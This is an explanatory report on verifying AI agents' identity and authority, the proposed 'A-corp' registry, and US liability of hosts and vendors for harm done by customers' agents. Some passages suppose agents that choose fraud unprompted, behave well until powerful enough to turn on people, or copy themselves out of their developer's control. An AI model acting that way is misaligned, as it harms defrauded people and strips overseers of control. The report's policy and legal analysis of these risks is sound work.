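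2. It attaches a header called Signature-Agent, which tells the site where the request claims to come from, in this case chatgpt.com.
3. The site fetches OpenAI's public key from a standard location at that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid and hasn't expired, whoever sent the request had the use of OpenAI's key.

The signature in Castle's example was valid for an hour. A thief who copied it couldn't use it at another site, and a site that tracks nonces would reject a second use on the same page. But the signature covered only where the request was going, so it didn't authenticate anything the agent typed into a form there.

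OpenAI, Google, AWS and Cloudflare already sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). The signing standard is unfinished. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) defines the header and the key directory, but the working group adopted the text as its own draft only on 1 September, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

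A related IETF proposal from May 2026, *Registry and Signature Agent card*, would let an agent's developer publish a card with the agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. Developers fill in the cards themselves, so the developer of a phishing agent could describe it as a web designer.

### Who operates it, and what they authorized

A signature can identify a crawler's operator as well as its software. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that a crawler like OpenAI's GPTBot does one repetitive job for the company that owns it. But a shopping agent on a shared platform works for a different person each time. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* calls this kind of service an intermediary, and warns site owners that they may trust the company running it without trusting every user.

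Payment companies have built credentials that go further. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September, and Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. The three overlap, and a shop might use only one of them. Suppose a baker asks an agent to register a domain name for the bakery for no more than $15, then goes to bed.

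1. *Linking a card.* The baker adds a card to the agent's platform. Under Mastercard's scheme, the platform must first register the agent. Mastercard then replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that only this agent can use, within limits the baker has agreed to.
2. *Giving the instruction.* Under AP2, the baker signs an "intent mandate" on a phone or computer. It records what the agent may buy, the maximum price and how long the permission lasts.
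3. *Approaching the seller.* Under Visa's protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its request to the registrar with a key that Visa has listed. The request indicates whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and can include data that helps the registrar recognise a returning customer.
4. *Agreeing on the order.* The registrar offers the name for $12 and signs that offer. If the baker were awake, AP2 would ask for a signature on this exact order. Since the baker is asleep, the agent completes the order itself, relying on the intent mandate.
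5. *Paying.* AP2 sends the card network and the baker's bank a "payment mandate", which tells them that an agent placed the order and that the customer wasn't present. The bank then approves or declines the payment.

The registrar now knows which platform sent the agent and has evidence that a cardholder approved a purchase of this kind. It may not know the baker's legal name, but the baker's bank does, and investigators can ask the bank. If the agent had paid $250, the baker could also use the signed limit in a dispute to prove that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

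These credentials work less well when an agent hires other agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says that each step in a chain of delegation should be able to narrow the permission but never widen it. The baker's agent could give a helper permission to spend $10, but not $20. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, handles one such step well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets a seller verify a whole chain. A registrar dealing with a helper's helper might therefore be unable to trace the order back to the baker.

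Many companies don't yet give each agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures in which 21.9% of organizations did so, while 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, the seller can't tell which of them placed an order.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, had published a concept paper on agent identity by April 2026. The paper listed five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation. NIST's separate AI centre had launched an initiative on agent standards in February. Otsuka and colleagues also found no federal law on AI identity, so card networks and large platforms are mostly setting the rules for now.

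### How it has behaved before

Suppose 5,000 people use the same shopping agent at one shop, and one of them keeps placing fraudulent orders. If the shop blocks the agent's signature, it also turns away 4,999 honest customers. In November 2026, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls that give its customers a way to avoid this. The next day, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argued more broadly that sites can see the agent but not the person using it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a site can now act against one abusive account without blocking the agent's other users.

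When a user logs in to a site, directly or through an agent, Cloudflare converts the login into a hashed User ID, a code that the site can't easily turn back into a name. The site can then review everything done under that code and block the code. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, each site has to switch the feature on, and it is still in early access for certain enterprise customers.

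The code is different at every site, which protects users' privacy but limits what a block can do. A registrar that blocked the fake bank's operator couldn't use the code to warn the company renting out the mail server. The operator could also open a new account with the registrar and get a new code. An agent that pays from a wallet without logging in has no code.

Cloudflare also keeps a record of how agents behave. To become "Verified", an agent must identify itself honestly and not abuse the access it gets, and Cloudflare removes agents that break its rules. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a new system that keeps checking whether verified bots follow robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, and whether they slow down when they get a notice that they are sending a server too many requests. These checks help site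 owners with overloaded servers, but they would not catch an agent that follows both rules while registering misspelled bank names as domains.

A good record is also useful only if it belongs to something that stays the same. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that new instructions can change an agent's behaviour without changing its credential. An agent with two years of honest purchases could get new instructions and still keep its record.

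People can abandon a bad record by taking a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, sellers have to treat all newcomers with suspicion, including honest ones, since any of them could be an old offender. Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person one pseudonym that they can't replace, which would let them stay anonymous but not start again. For agents, somebody would still have to check that each operator got only one.

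### The A-corp proposal

None of these credentials establishes who is legally responsible for what an agent does. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears that responsibility. They propose a legal registry that ties each agent to an identified person and lets that person's permission be revoked while the agent is running.

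*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) goes further by proposing a new kind of company for agents to act through. It begins with an imaginary household that accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and send cheaper agents to probe the router. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

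Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the agent as something with stable goals that a penalty could influence. They think the law needs both, because operators can't watch everything their agents do, and punishing a person who couldn't have prevented the harm doesn't deter anyone.

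One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Whoever formed one would have to disclose its owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. The AI in charge would hold a secret key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything done with those credentials would legally be the A-corp's own act, so it couldn't blame another agent for exceeding its instructions.

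A registrar would check an agent's signature against a national registry in a fraction of a second. The registry could also list what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. An order outside those limits would fail like a card payment over the limit.

Arbel and colleagues expect many sellers to want this check, but they give four reasons why a voluntary system wouldn't be enough. Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, never chose to deal with the agent. Some agents would present false credentials. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers because their trade is illegal. Others would rather not know, since checking costs money and might lose them business. The proposal would therefore require agents to register before taking significant economic actions, and require businesses to check their credentials. As one possible penalty, a business that failed to check could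 be held jointly liable, which usually means that a victim could collect the full loss from it. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a lighter version covering only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

This would be a large change for a pensioner defrauded by the fake bank site. If the registrar had sold the forty domains to an unregistered agent, she might be able to recover her savings from the registrar. If the registrar had checked a valid A-corp credential, she would have no claim against it under this rule, however suspicious the names were. She could sue the A-corp, but Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for its owners, at least to begin with. They reply that the owners would still lose their investment, courts can already hold owners personally liable in some cases, and legislatures could remove the limit if it proved too generous. But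 an operator planning a fraud would presumably invest as little as possible.

The thick half of the proposal depends on an economic argument. Every agent needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, and an A-corp that broke the law would risk losing both. The AIs running it would therefore have reason to obey the law and to keep out agents that might break it. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

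This seems plausible for an agent that wants to stay in business for years, but much less so for an agent with one destructive goal, which would need its resources only until it had finished. Arbel and colleagues consider an agent that behaves well until it is powerful enough to turn on people. They reply that A-corps would keep the agent's assets where courts could seize them, make lawful trade more attractive, and give other A-corps a reason to help stop it. All three replies depend on somebody noticing in time. An agent that needed only a few cheap purchases could make them under a valid credential and leave very little to seize.

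Arbel and colleagues expect that an AI that had copied itself out of its developer's control would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers with enforceable contracts. But sellers like Conway already take payment in advance from anyone, so they have little need to enforce a contract. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to replicate without access to a data centre. An agent that could do that would have less need to buy computing power.

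The duty to check would also be hard to apply. It would cover agents but not humans buying for themselves, so a seller would first have to work out which kind of customer it had. An agent using an ordinary browser and its operator's card could pose as a person. If courts held sellers liable every time they mistook an agent for a person, sellers would start demanding proof from everyone, including the people the proposal is meant to leave alone.

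### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

Suppose the baker is a fraudster who instructs the agent to register forty misspellings of a bank's name for up to $15 each. The fraudster signs the mandate, the agent stays within it, and the fraudster's bank approves the payments, so every signature is valid. Like a bank's identity checks, the credentials could lead investigators to the operator afterwards, but they don't show what the names are for. Somebody would have to read the order and question the names to suspect fraud.

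Even the operator's identity is reliable only if the operator controls the key. The activist who ran a campaign on stolen API keys could have used a stolen agent credential just as easily. Short expiry times and spending limits reduce the damage, but a thief who has the private key itself can keep making new signatures until the owner notices and cancels it. People can also lend or sell their credentials. Criminals already collect verified exchange accounts in bulk, and a registry would give them another kind of account to collect. An A-corp's listed owner might be someone who took a few hundred dollars to sign a form. Arbel and colleagues promise to address the problem of criminals who switch identities, but their chapter on objections doesn't do so.

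A seller may learn more from a missing credential than from a valid one, depending on how many honest agents have credentials. The example below uses the earlier population of 1,000,000 agents, 100 of them harmful, with invented adoption rates.

| Who carries a credential | Harmful agents among those with one | Harmful agents among those without |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of harmless agents, 1% of harmful ones | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 9,600 |
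| 95% of harmless agents, 50% of harmful ones | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A missing credential tells a seller almost nothing when few agents have credentials, because the agents without them are about as risky as agents in general. Once almost all honest agents have credentials, an agent without one is ten times as likely as average to be harmful. That would justify a closer look but hardly a ban, because a seller that refused every agent without a credential would turn away about 50,000 harmless customers to stop 50 harmful ones, and another 50 harmful agents that have credentials would still get in.

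Voluntary schemes are likely to stay close to the first row for some time. Cloudflare made identity optional in the agent wallets it announced in August 2026, according to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026). An operator with something to hide can leave identity out, and an ownerless agent may have nobody to vouch for it.

### Anonymous users and small developers

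Compulsory credentials would catch more of these agents but, like identity checks at sign-up, they would also expose lawful users who need to stay anonymous. Arbel and colleagues compare their scheme to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card while the bank keeps the cardholder's details. But they also want ownership of A-corps to be on the public record, where any shop could look it up. To provide the privacy they describe, the registry would have to keep owners' names confidential unless a court ordered their disclosure.

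Cryptography can protect privacy better, but it can also make agents harder to hold accountable. Privacy Pass, a standard that Cloudflare has supported since 2019, lets a user prove that they passed an earlier check without revealing who they are or linking one visit to the next. Newer designs would let an agent prove that it has a good history with a service without giving a name. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft from July, would let a site limit how many requests each anonymous agent makes. It can't support lists of banned agents or audits of an agent's conduct, because both require the site to recognise the agent when it returns. Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties, decentralization, anonymity and accountability, and nobody has widely deployed one that makes the same user both anonymous and accountable.

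Anonymous proof might be enough for small purchases that don't justify an identity check, but sites may start asking for more than they need once the technology makes it easy. Cloudflare itself warns that a site could demand proof of a particular brand of device, or of an Apple or Google account, excluding everyone without one.

Large companies would find any of these schemes easier to join. Anyone can publish a key and sign requests with it, but the signature helps only if sites trust the key, and many sites rely on Cloudflare's list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that developers have to apply to join the list and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. According to Cloudflare's documentation, its dashboard doesn't give rejected applicants a reason. A company like OpenAI can easily meet such conditions, but a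 student who runs an agent on a laptop twice a month probably can't, even though the same person is behind that agent every time.

Cloudflare says no single gatekeeper should control who can take part. In November it announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take its proposals on agent identity to the IETF and other standards bodies. But Rijo reports that Cloudflare hasn't named the members, so small developers can't yet tell whether anyone in the coalition represents them.

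## Liability in the United States for harm a customer does

A credential may help a victim find the operator of the agent that harmed them, but the operator may live abroad or have no money. The victim might then try to sue the businesses that sold the agent its server, domain names or model access, but this is difficult in the United States. Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for harm, makes a business responsible mainly for its own conduct. To make it pay for a customer's conduct, a victim usually needs to prove secondary liability, which is responsibility for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. The Supreme Court has recently made this harder to prove in several kinds of case. When the customer is an AI agent, the victim faces another difficulty, because secondary liability requires that a person committed the wrong.

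### The usual rule and its exceptions

State courts developed most US tort law case by case, and they start from the rule that nobody has a general duty to control other people. Under that rule, a hardware shop doesn't have to find out what its customers do with the crowbars it sells them.

The main exceptions come from special relationships. Parents must take reasonable care to control young children, and prisons must take reasonable care to control dangerous inmates. A hotel must take reasonable care to protect its guests from other people. A hosting company has no such relationship with someone who receives a phishing email from one of its servers. It has a closer relationship with its customer, whose server it can switch off. But a telephone company can also disconnect a caller, and courts don't generally hold that this gives it a duty to stop the caller's crimes.

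Another exception is *negligent entrustment*, which means handing a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to an obviously drunk friend. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, a supplier is liable if it knew or had reason to know that the recipient was likely to create an unreasonable risk of physical harm. A victim doesn't have to prove that the supplier wanted the harm, so the rule looks promising against a provider that has seen an agent's stated aim.

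However, the rule fits most digital sales badly. It covers physical things, but a rented server stays in the host's building and an API vendor supplies only data. Courts have mostly applied the rule to things like cars and guns, which can kill when someone misuses them. It would fit an agent's order for a toxic chemical much better than an order for a domain name, though suits over dangerous goods have other complications.

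A further obstacle for the pensioner who lost her savings to the fake bank site is that US negligence law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or damaged property (Ketan Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit, but it couldn't recover for the accountants' carelessness because it had no special relationship with them. The pensioner would probably fail against a careless registrar for the same reason. People who fell ill because an agent poisoned a reservoir would not face this obstacle, but they would still have to show that the provider owed them a duty and that its carelessness caused their illness.

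### Twitter v. Taamneh and knowing about misuse

A victim can avoid the limits of negligence law by suing the provider for aiding and abetting the customer. In 2017 Abdulkadir Masharipov attacked the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for ISIS, killing Nawras Alassaf and 38 other people. Alassaf's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, which allows suits against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to stop it.

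The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. The burglar's partner had kept the accounts and typed the letters for the business of selling what he stole. The appeals court held the partner liable for the killing, despite having played no part in the break-in. Under *Halberstam*, a plaintiff must show three things:

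1. The person whom the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

To decide whether help was substantial, courts consider what the wrong was, how much the defendant helped and for how long, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind. The Court said the purpose of this inquiry is to identify people who consciously and culpably took part in a wrong to help it succeed. Courts also weigh help and knowledge together, so a defendant who helped a great deal may be liable on weaker evidence of what it knew, and strong evidence of knowledge may make up for less help.

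The family had shown the first two elements, that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some part in its activities. But the family didn't allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack or that the companies had treated ISIS differently from their billions of other users. The recommendation algorithms matched ISIS videos with likely viewers the same way they matched cooking videos. The remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to act, and the Court required much stronger evidence of help and knowledge before it would treat inaction as aiding. Otherwise, it reasoned, the companies would be liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

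The opinion leaves some room for other suits. In a passage quoted in a law professor's commentary, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test*, the Court says that a seller of routine services might be liable if it provided them in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods. The Court's example was *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. The Court also said that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers who use a service for illegal purposes, but that such a duty may exist in some situations. Justice Jackson stressed in a separate opinion that cases with different allegations and evidence might end differently (Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*).

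A commentary published by Lawfare, a legal affairs site, objects that the Court described the platforms as if they were phone companies, although they regularly remove posts and ban users. This could matter for an API vendor that scans every request, because the Court counted it in the platforms' favour that they apparently let most content through without inspecting it. A plaintiff might argue that the vendor examined a customer and chose to keep serving it. A fairly good reply is that a company that scans for misuse in order to stop it isn't trying to help the misuse succeed.

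### Cox v. Sony and intent

The platforms in *Taamneh* had general knowledge of misuse, whereas Cox, the internet service provider in *Cox v. Sony*, had received complaints about particular accounts. Cox has about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm called MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing, and over roughly two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices, more than 200 a day. Each identified the internet address of a subscriber's connection.

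According to the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox sent a warning after the second infringement notice about an account, then suspended service until the subscriber responded, and considered termination after 13 notices. Cox said this system ended 98% of the infringement it had identified. Sony replied that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in this period but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 per work. The appeals court set aside that amount but still held Cox liable for contributing to the infringement, because it had kept supplying customers it knew would infringe.

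On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's opinion. It holds that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

- *Inducement.* The provider actively encouraged infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), for example, file-sharing companies had promoted their software as a tool for copying music illegally.
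- *A service tailored to infringement.* The service has no substantial lawful use. Sony itself had won a case on this point in 1984, because people could use its Betamax video recorder to watch a programme later as well as to make illegal copies.

Cox had done neither, and knowing about infringement without doing enough to stop it did not make it liable. Sony also relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields internet providers from liability if they terminate the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Sony argued that Congress wouldn't have created this protection if providers faced no liability without it. The Court answered that the Act only gives providers a defence and doesn't make anyone liable.

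Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, reached the same result for a different reason. They would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another basis for copyright liability. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but a court can infer intent from what the defendant knew. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, may be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot.

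Sotomayor thought Cox knew too little to support that inference. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be any member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were regional internet companies with thousands of users of their own. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court had rejected a similar claim against gun makers, partly because Mexico hadn't shown that they knew which dealers were supplying drug cartels.

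Sotomayor also described a customer who walks into a shop and explains that another provider has just cut off their connection after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell this customer a new connection without risking liability. An agent that tells a host why it needs a server is in much the same position.

### How far the copyright ruling reaches

*Cox* interprets copyright law and doesn't bind a state court hearing a fraud claim, but its influence will probably spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that it will also make copyright suits harder to win against AI companies, social networks and online marketplaces. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a law professor's guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, predicts that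 defendants will also use it in trademark cases.

The Supreme Court showed similar reluctance three months later in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that the US technology company Cisco had designed a surveillance system for China that enabled the authorities to find and torture them. One plaintiff sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. The Court held that the Act doesn't cover people who aid torture, because Congress hadn't provided for that. It also refused to let courts create new claims for violations of international law under another statute. A victim who sues a provider under a federal law that doesn't mention aiding will now struggle to win, even if the provider helped the wrongdoer far more than Cox did.

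The pensioner would sue under state law, which is more favourable to her. Many states recognise claims for aiding and abetting fraud, usually if the defendant actually knew of the fraud and gave substantial help. A California appeals court held in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005) that even ordinary banking transactions can be substantial help if the bank actually knew it was assisting a specific wrong. The plaintiffs lost because they hadn't adequately alleged that knowledge. State courts may look to *Taamneh* and *Cox* for guidance, but they can keep their own rule.

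### An ordinary host that learns the aim

Suppose an agent asks a hosting company for help because its emails keep bouncing. It pastes its instructions into the request, which are to collect passwords from a named bank's customers and empty their accounts. An employee reads the instructions but fixes the mail server anyway and leaves the agent's hosting account open. The next day, a pensioner receives one of the emails.

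The rule in *Cox* doesn't govern a fraud claim. If it did, the host would win, because it didn't encourage fraud and mail servers have many lawful uses. Under *Taamneh*, the host could argue that it gives every customer the same technical support. This argument is much weaker than Twitter's was, since the host knew which customer planned the fraud, how it would work and whose customers it targeted, and then repaired the equipment that sent the emails. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, a court could infer intent from these facts. A state court that followed *Casey* could do the same, so the host would be at real risk of having to pay.

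Small changes to the facts would improve the host's position considerably. If the employee had ignored the request and left a running server alone, the host could describe itself as a bystander. If only an automated filter had read the instructions, the pensioner would have to persuade a court that the host actually knew what was in them. If the account belonged to a platform that runs agents for thousands of people, the host might not know which of them was planning the fraud, much as Cox didn't know who was using a regional company's connection.

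A very general aim, such as ChaosGPT's instruction to destroy humanity, would also be hard to use against the host. Nobody can sue for aiding a wrong that hasn't happened, and the host could reasonably doubt that it ever would. If the agent later stole money to pay for its plans, the pensioner would have to show that theft was a foreseeable part of what the host had knowingly helped. A host may therefore face more liability if it reads a narrow, believable plan to defraud one bank's customers than if it reads a threat against everyone.

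### A service that advertises no identity checks

Suppose another host advertises servers for AI agents with no account, name or identity check. It never asks what customers want, and its staff read nothing customers send. An agent rents a server there for the same fraud.

This host has done more than the ordinary one to attract bad customers, but the pensioner may have a worse case against it. It doesn't know about the fraud, it treats the agent like any other customer, and its servers have plenty of lawful uses. It advertises anonymity, which also appeals to journalists and to people who don't want another company storing their passport. Under *Cox*, a copyright owner would need evidence that the host encouraged infringement, and an advertisement for privacy isn't evidence of that.

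The host would be at greater risk of liability if it advertised that it ignores complaints from banks, or offered discounts to agents banned elsewhere. In *Grokster*, the companies had courted users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for piracy, and had not tried to filter out illegal copies. The lack of filters supported the other evidence of intent but would not have been enough alone. Likewise, a missing identity check could help prove that a host wanted criminals as customers if its advertising or internal emails also suggested it. Sotomayor accepts in her opinion that even under the majority's rule, a provider is liable if it promotes its service as friendly to infringement.

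The pensioner could also argue that the host was wilfully blind, but that would be hard to prove about one anonymous customer. It would be easier if the host had deleted a detailed complaint about that customer without reading it.

The law gives hosts a reason not to read their customers' instructions, because a host that never reads them is fairly safe from liability until somebody complains. An honest host that does read them can still protect itself by acting on what it finds.

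### Section 230

Even a victim with a good claim may lose because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". This protection was the main reason early websites were not liable for everything their users wrote. A host or API vendor would probably count as an interactive computer service, because the definition broadly covers services that give many users access to a server.

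Section 230 blocks many state-law claims, including some against companies that knew about the harmful material. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a company keeps this protection after receiving a complaint, because deciding whether to remove a post is part of publishing. If the pensioner's bank had reported the fake login page and the host had left it up, the host could rely on *Zeran*. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges or claims under intellectual property law, so Cox couldn't have used it against Sony.

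This part of the defence depends on who provided the information. A host can meet it easily if an operator set the agent running, because the page came from someone else. An API vendor has a weaker argument when its own model wrote the page. The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and a company whose model chose every word seems at least partly responsible. At the 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the statute might not protect AI-generated text. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the statute, has said that it doesn't. The vendor could reply that the model only carried out the customer's instructions, which would be more convincing if the customer had supplied the wording. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

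An agent with no owner could also complicate the host's defence. An information content provider has to be a person or entity, and an agent that has escaped human control may be neither. The host would probably point to the vendor whose model wrote the page as the provider, but that argument would be doubtful if the agent was running its own copy of the model on a rented machine.

The victim may have a claim that isn't about publishing. The pensioner could sue the host for renting a mail server to a customer it knew was a fraudster, instead of suing over the page. Renting out equipment isn't obviously publishing, and neither is processing a payment. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), an appeals court let a city penalise rental websites for taking bookings for unlicensed homes, because the city was regulating the bookings and not the listings.

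The same court had been more generous to providers in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), where it allowed both a web host and a payment processor to use Section 230 against state-law claims over their customers' websites. So Section 230 may protect a processor even when the victim bases the claim on a payment. A court might ask whether the provider could have prevented the harm without reviewing anyone's content. A host could do that by refusing to rent a server to a known fraudster, but a judge might still see the claim as an attempt to hold the host liable for emails that somebody else wrote.

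*Gonzalez* could have clarified this. The family of another ISIS victim had sued Google, partly for sharing advertising revenue with ISIS through YouTube. According to the Supreme Court's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., Petitioners v. Google LLC*, the appeals court held that Section 230 blocked most of the family's claims but not the ones about shared revenue, which the appeals court dismissed for other reasons. The Supreme Court had agreed to interpret Section 230, but it decided that the claims failed under *Taamneh* and avoided the question, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

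### When no person has committed the wrong

Under *Taamneh*, a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting only if it helped "another person" commit an actual wrong. It is easy to show that a person committed the wrong when a human gunman attacks a nightclub. But an AI agent isn't a person in law and, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out in *Agentic AI Part II*, it can't appear in court. In Singapore, a working group convened by the government agency IMDA (2026) asked who bears the loss if an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards.

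Whether this affects the pensioner depends on how the fraud began. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, so somebody must have had one.

| What happened | Did a person commit fraud? | Aiding claim against a host that knew |
|---|---|---|
| The operator told the agent to build the fake bank site | Yes, the operator | Possible |
| The operator asked for profit and the agent chose fraud | Probably not, unless the operator found out and let it continue | Weak |
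| The agent escaped its operator's control and chose fraud | Probably not | Very weak |

The pensioner could sue the host without finding or naming the operator, just as the family in *Taamneh* sued the platforms without suing ISIS. She would still have to prove that some person had planned the fraud. This could be hard if the only evidence was an agent's logs, and the host would have a strong incentive to suggest that the agent had thought of it alone.

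Strangely, in the last two rows, the host could know exactly what the agent was doing, help it, and still escape a claim for aiding fraud, because no human intended the fraud. If a human employee had done the same thing under the same vague instructions, the employee would be the wrongdoer and the host could be liable. There are several ways to fill this gap, each with supporters.

### Treating the operator as the wrongdoer

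Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they use someone else to commit. An adult who sends a small child to steal a purse is guilty of the theft, even though the child isn't. The same reasoning works well for an operator who orders an agent to commit fraud, but it doesn't apply if the operator asked for something innocent and the agent committed fraud anyway.

Employment law may reach further, since an employer is usually liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer forbade them. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Anat Lior, among others, for the view that courts should hold users and developers responsible for agents in a similar way. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), tort law will struggle with the long, partly hidden chains of cause and effect that arise when agents run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and send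 messages for their users. Under an employer-style rule, the victim would at least not have to prove that the user or developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan uses an example to show the limits of comparing agents to employees. A user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. An employer wouldn't normally be liable if an employee did that, because the fraud had nothing to do with the job. The user would be easier to hold liable if the agent had instead lied to a supplier to get cheaper balloons.

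Using this approach against a provider is also circular. An employer is liable because the employee committed a wrong. If an agent can't commit a wrong, the operator isn't responsible for one and the host hasn't aided one. A court would have to treat the agent's behaviour as a wrong for this purpose. Ramakrishnan thinks that is reasonable for intentional acts, because an agent that hires a hitman is pursuing a goal, and that is enough for intention in law whether or not the agent is conscious. Others doubt that AI systems have intentions at all. Even if Ramakrishnan is right, when an agent has no operator, nobody is in the employer's position.

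### Suing the provider for its own negligence

A victim who sues the provider for its own negligence doesn't need to find another wrongdoer. The court would ask whether a reasonable host would have kept the agent's server running, and the agent's state of mind would hardly matter. If the harm was physical, the victim may have a claim under existing law, but would have to overcome the general rule that no one has a duty to control others. The pensioner's case would probably fail under the economic loss rule before the court considered whether the host had been careless.

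Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes" and illustrates them with a stock trader who also trains parrots. If a parrot escapes and talks convincingly about share prices, a listener who loses money on its advice can't sue the trader. Under current negligence law, people defrauded by a carelessly built agent couldn't sue its developer either. Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty on AI developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a human did them.

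Ramakrishnan argues that this would be a modest step. Developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and courts have created new duties before, for example to protect privacy. A general duty to prevent fraud by others would be too broad, since a programming teacher might be sued when a former student turned to online crime. California's suit against OpenAI over its agents' conduct also focuses on the company's own safeguards.

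The proposal mainly concerns developers, but it leaves room for narrower duties on their suppliers. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an AI developer's model runs security systems that can lock a shop's doors, and it keeps unlawfully detaining people. A cloud company provides the developer with computing power while recklessly disregarding strong evidence of the detentions. Ramakrishnan thinks the cloud company should be liable alongside the developer, though perhaps only for recklessness or gross negligence, which is much more serious than an ordinary mistake.

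That standard would cover a host that ignored an agent's plain statement of its aim but spare one that missed a single fraudster among thousands of customers. Sparing the second host seems right because a detector would raise many false alarms. But no court appears to have adopted the standard for hosts, and it might make providers even less willing to look for evidence. Ramakrishnan makes the same criticism of liability for developers, who may avoid investigating risks if what they find can be used against them in court. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that safety rules that apply before anyone is harmed are also urgently needed.

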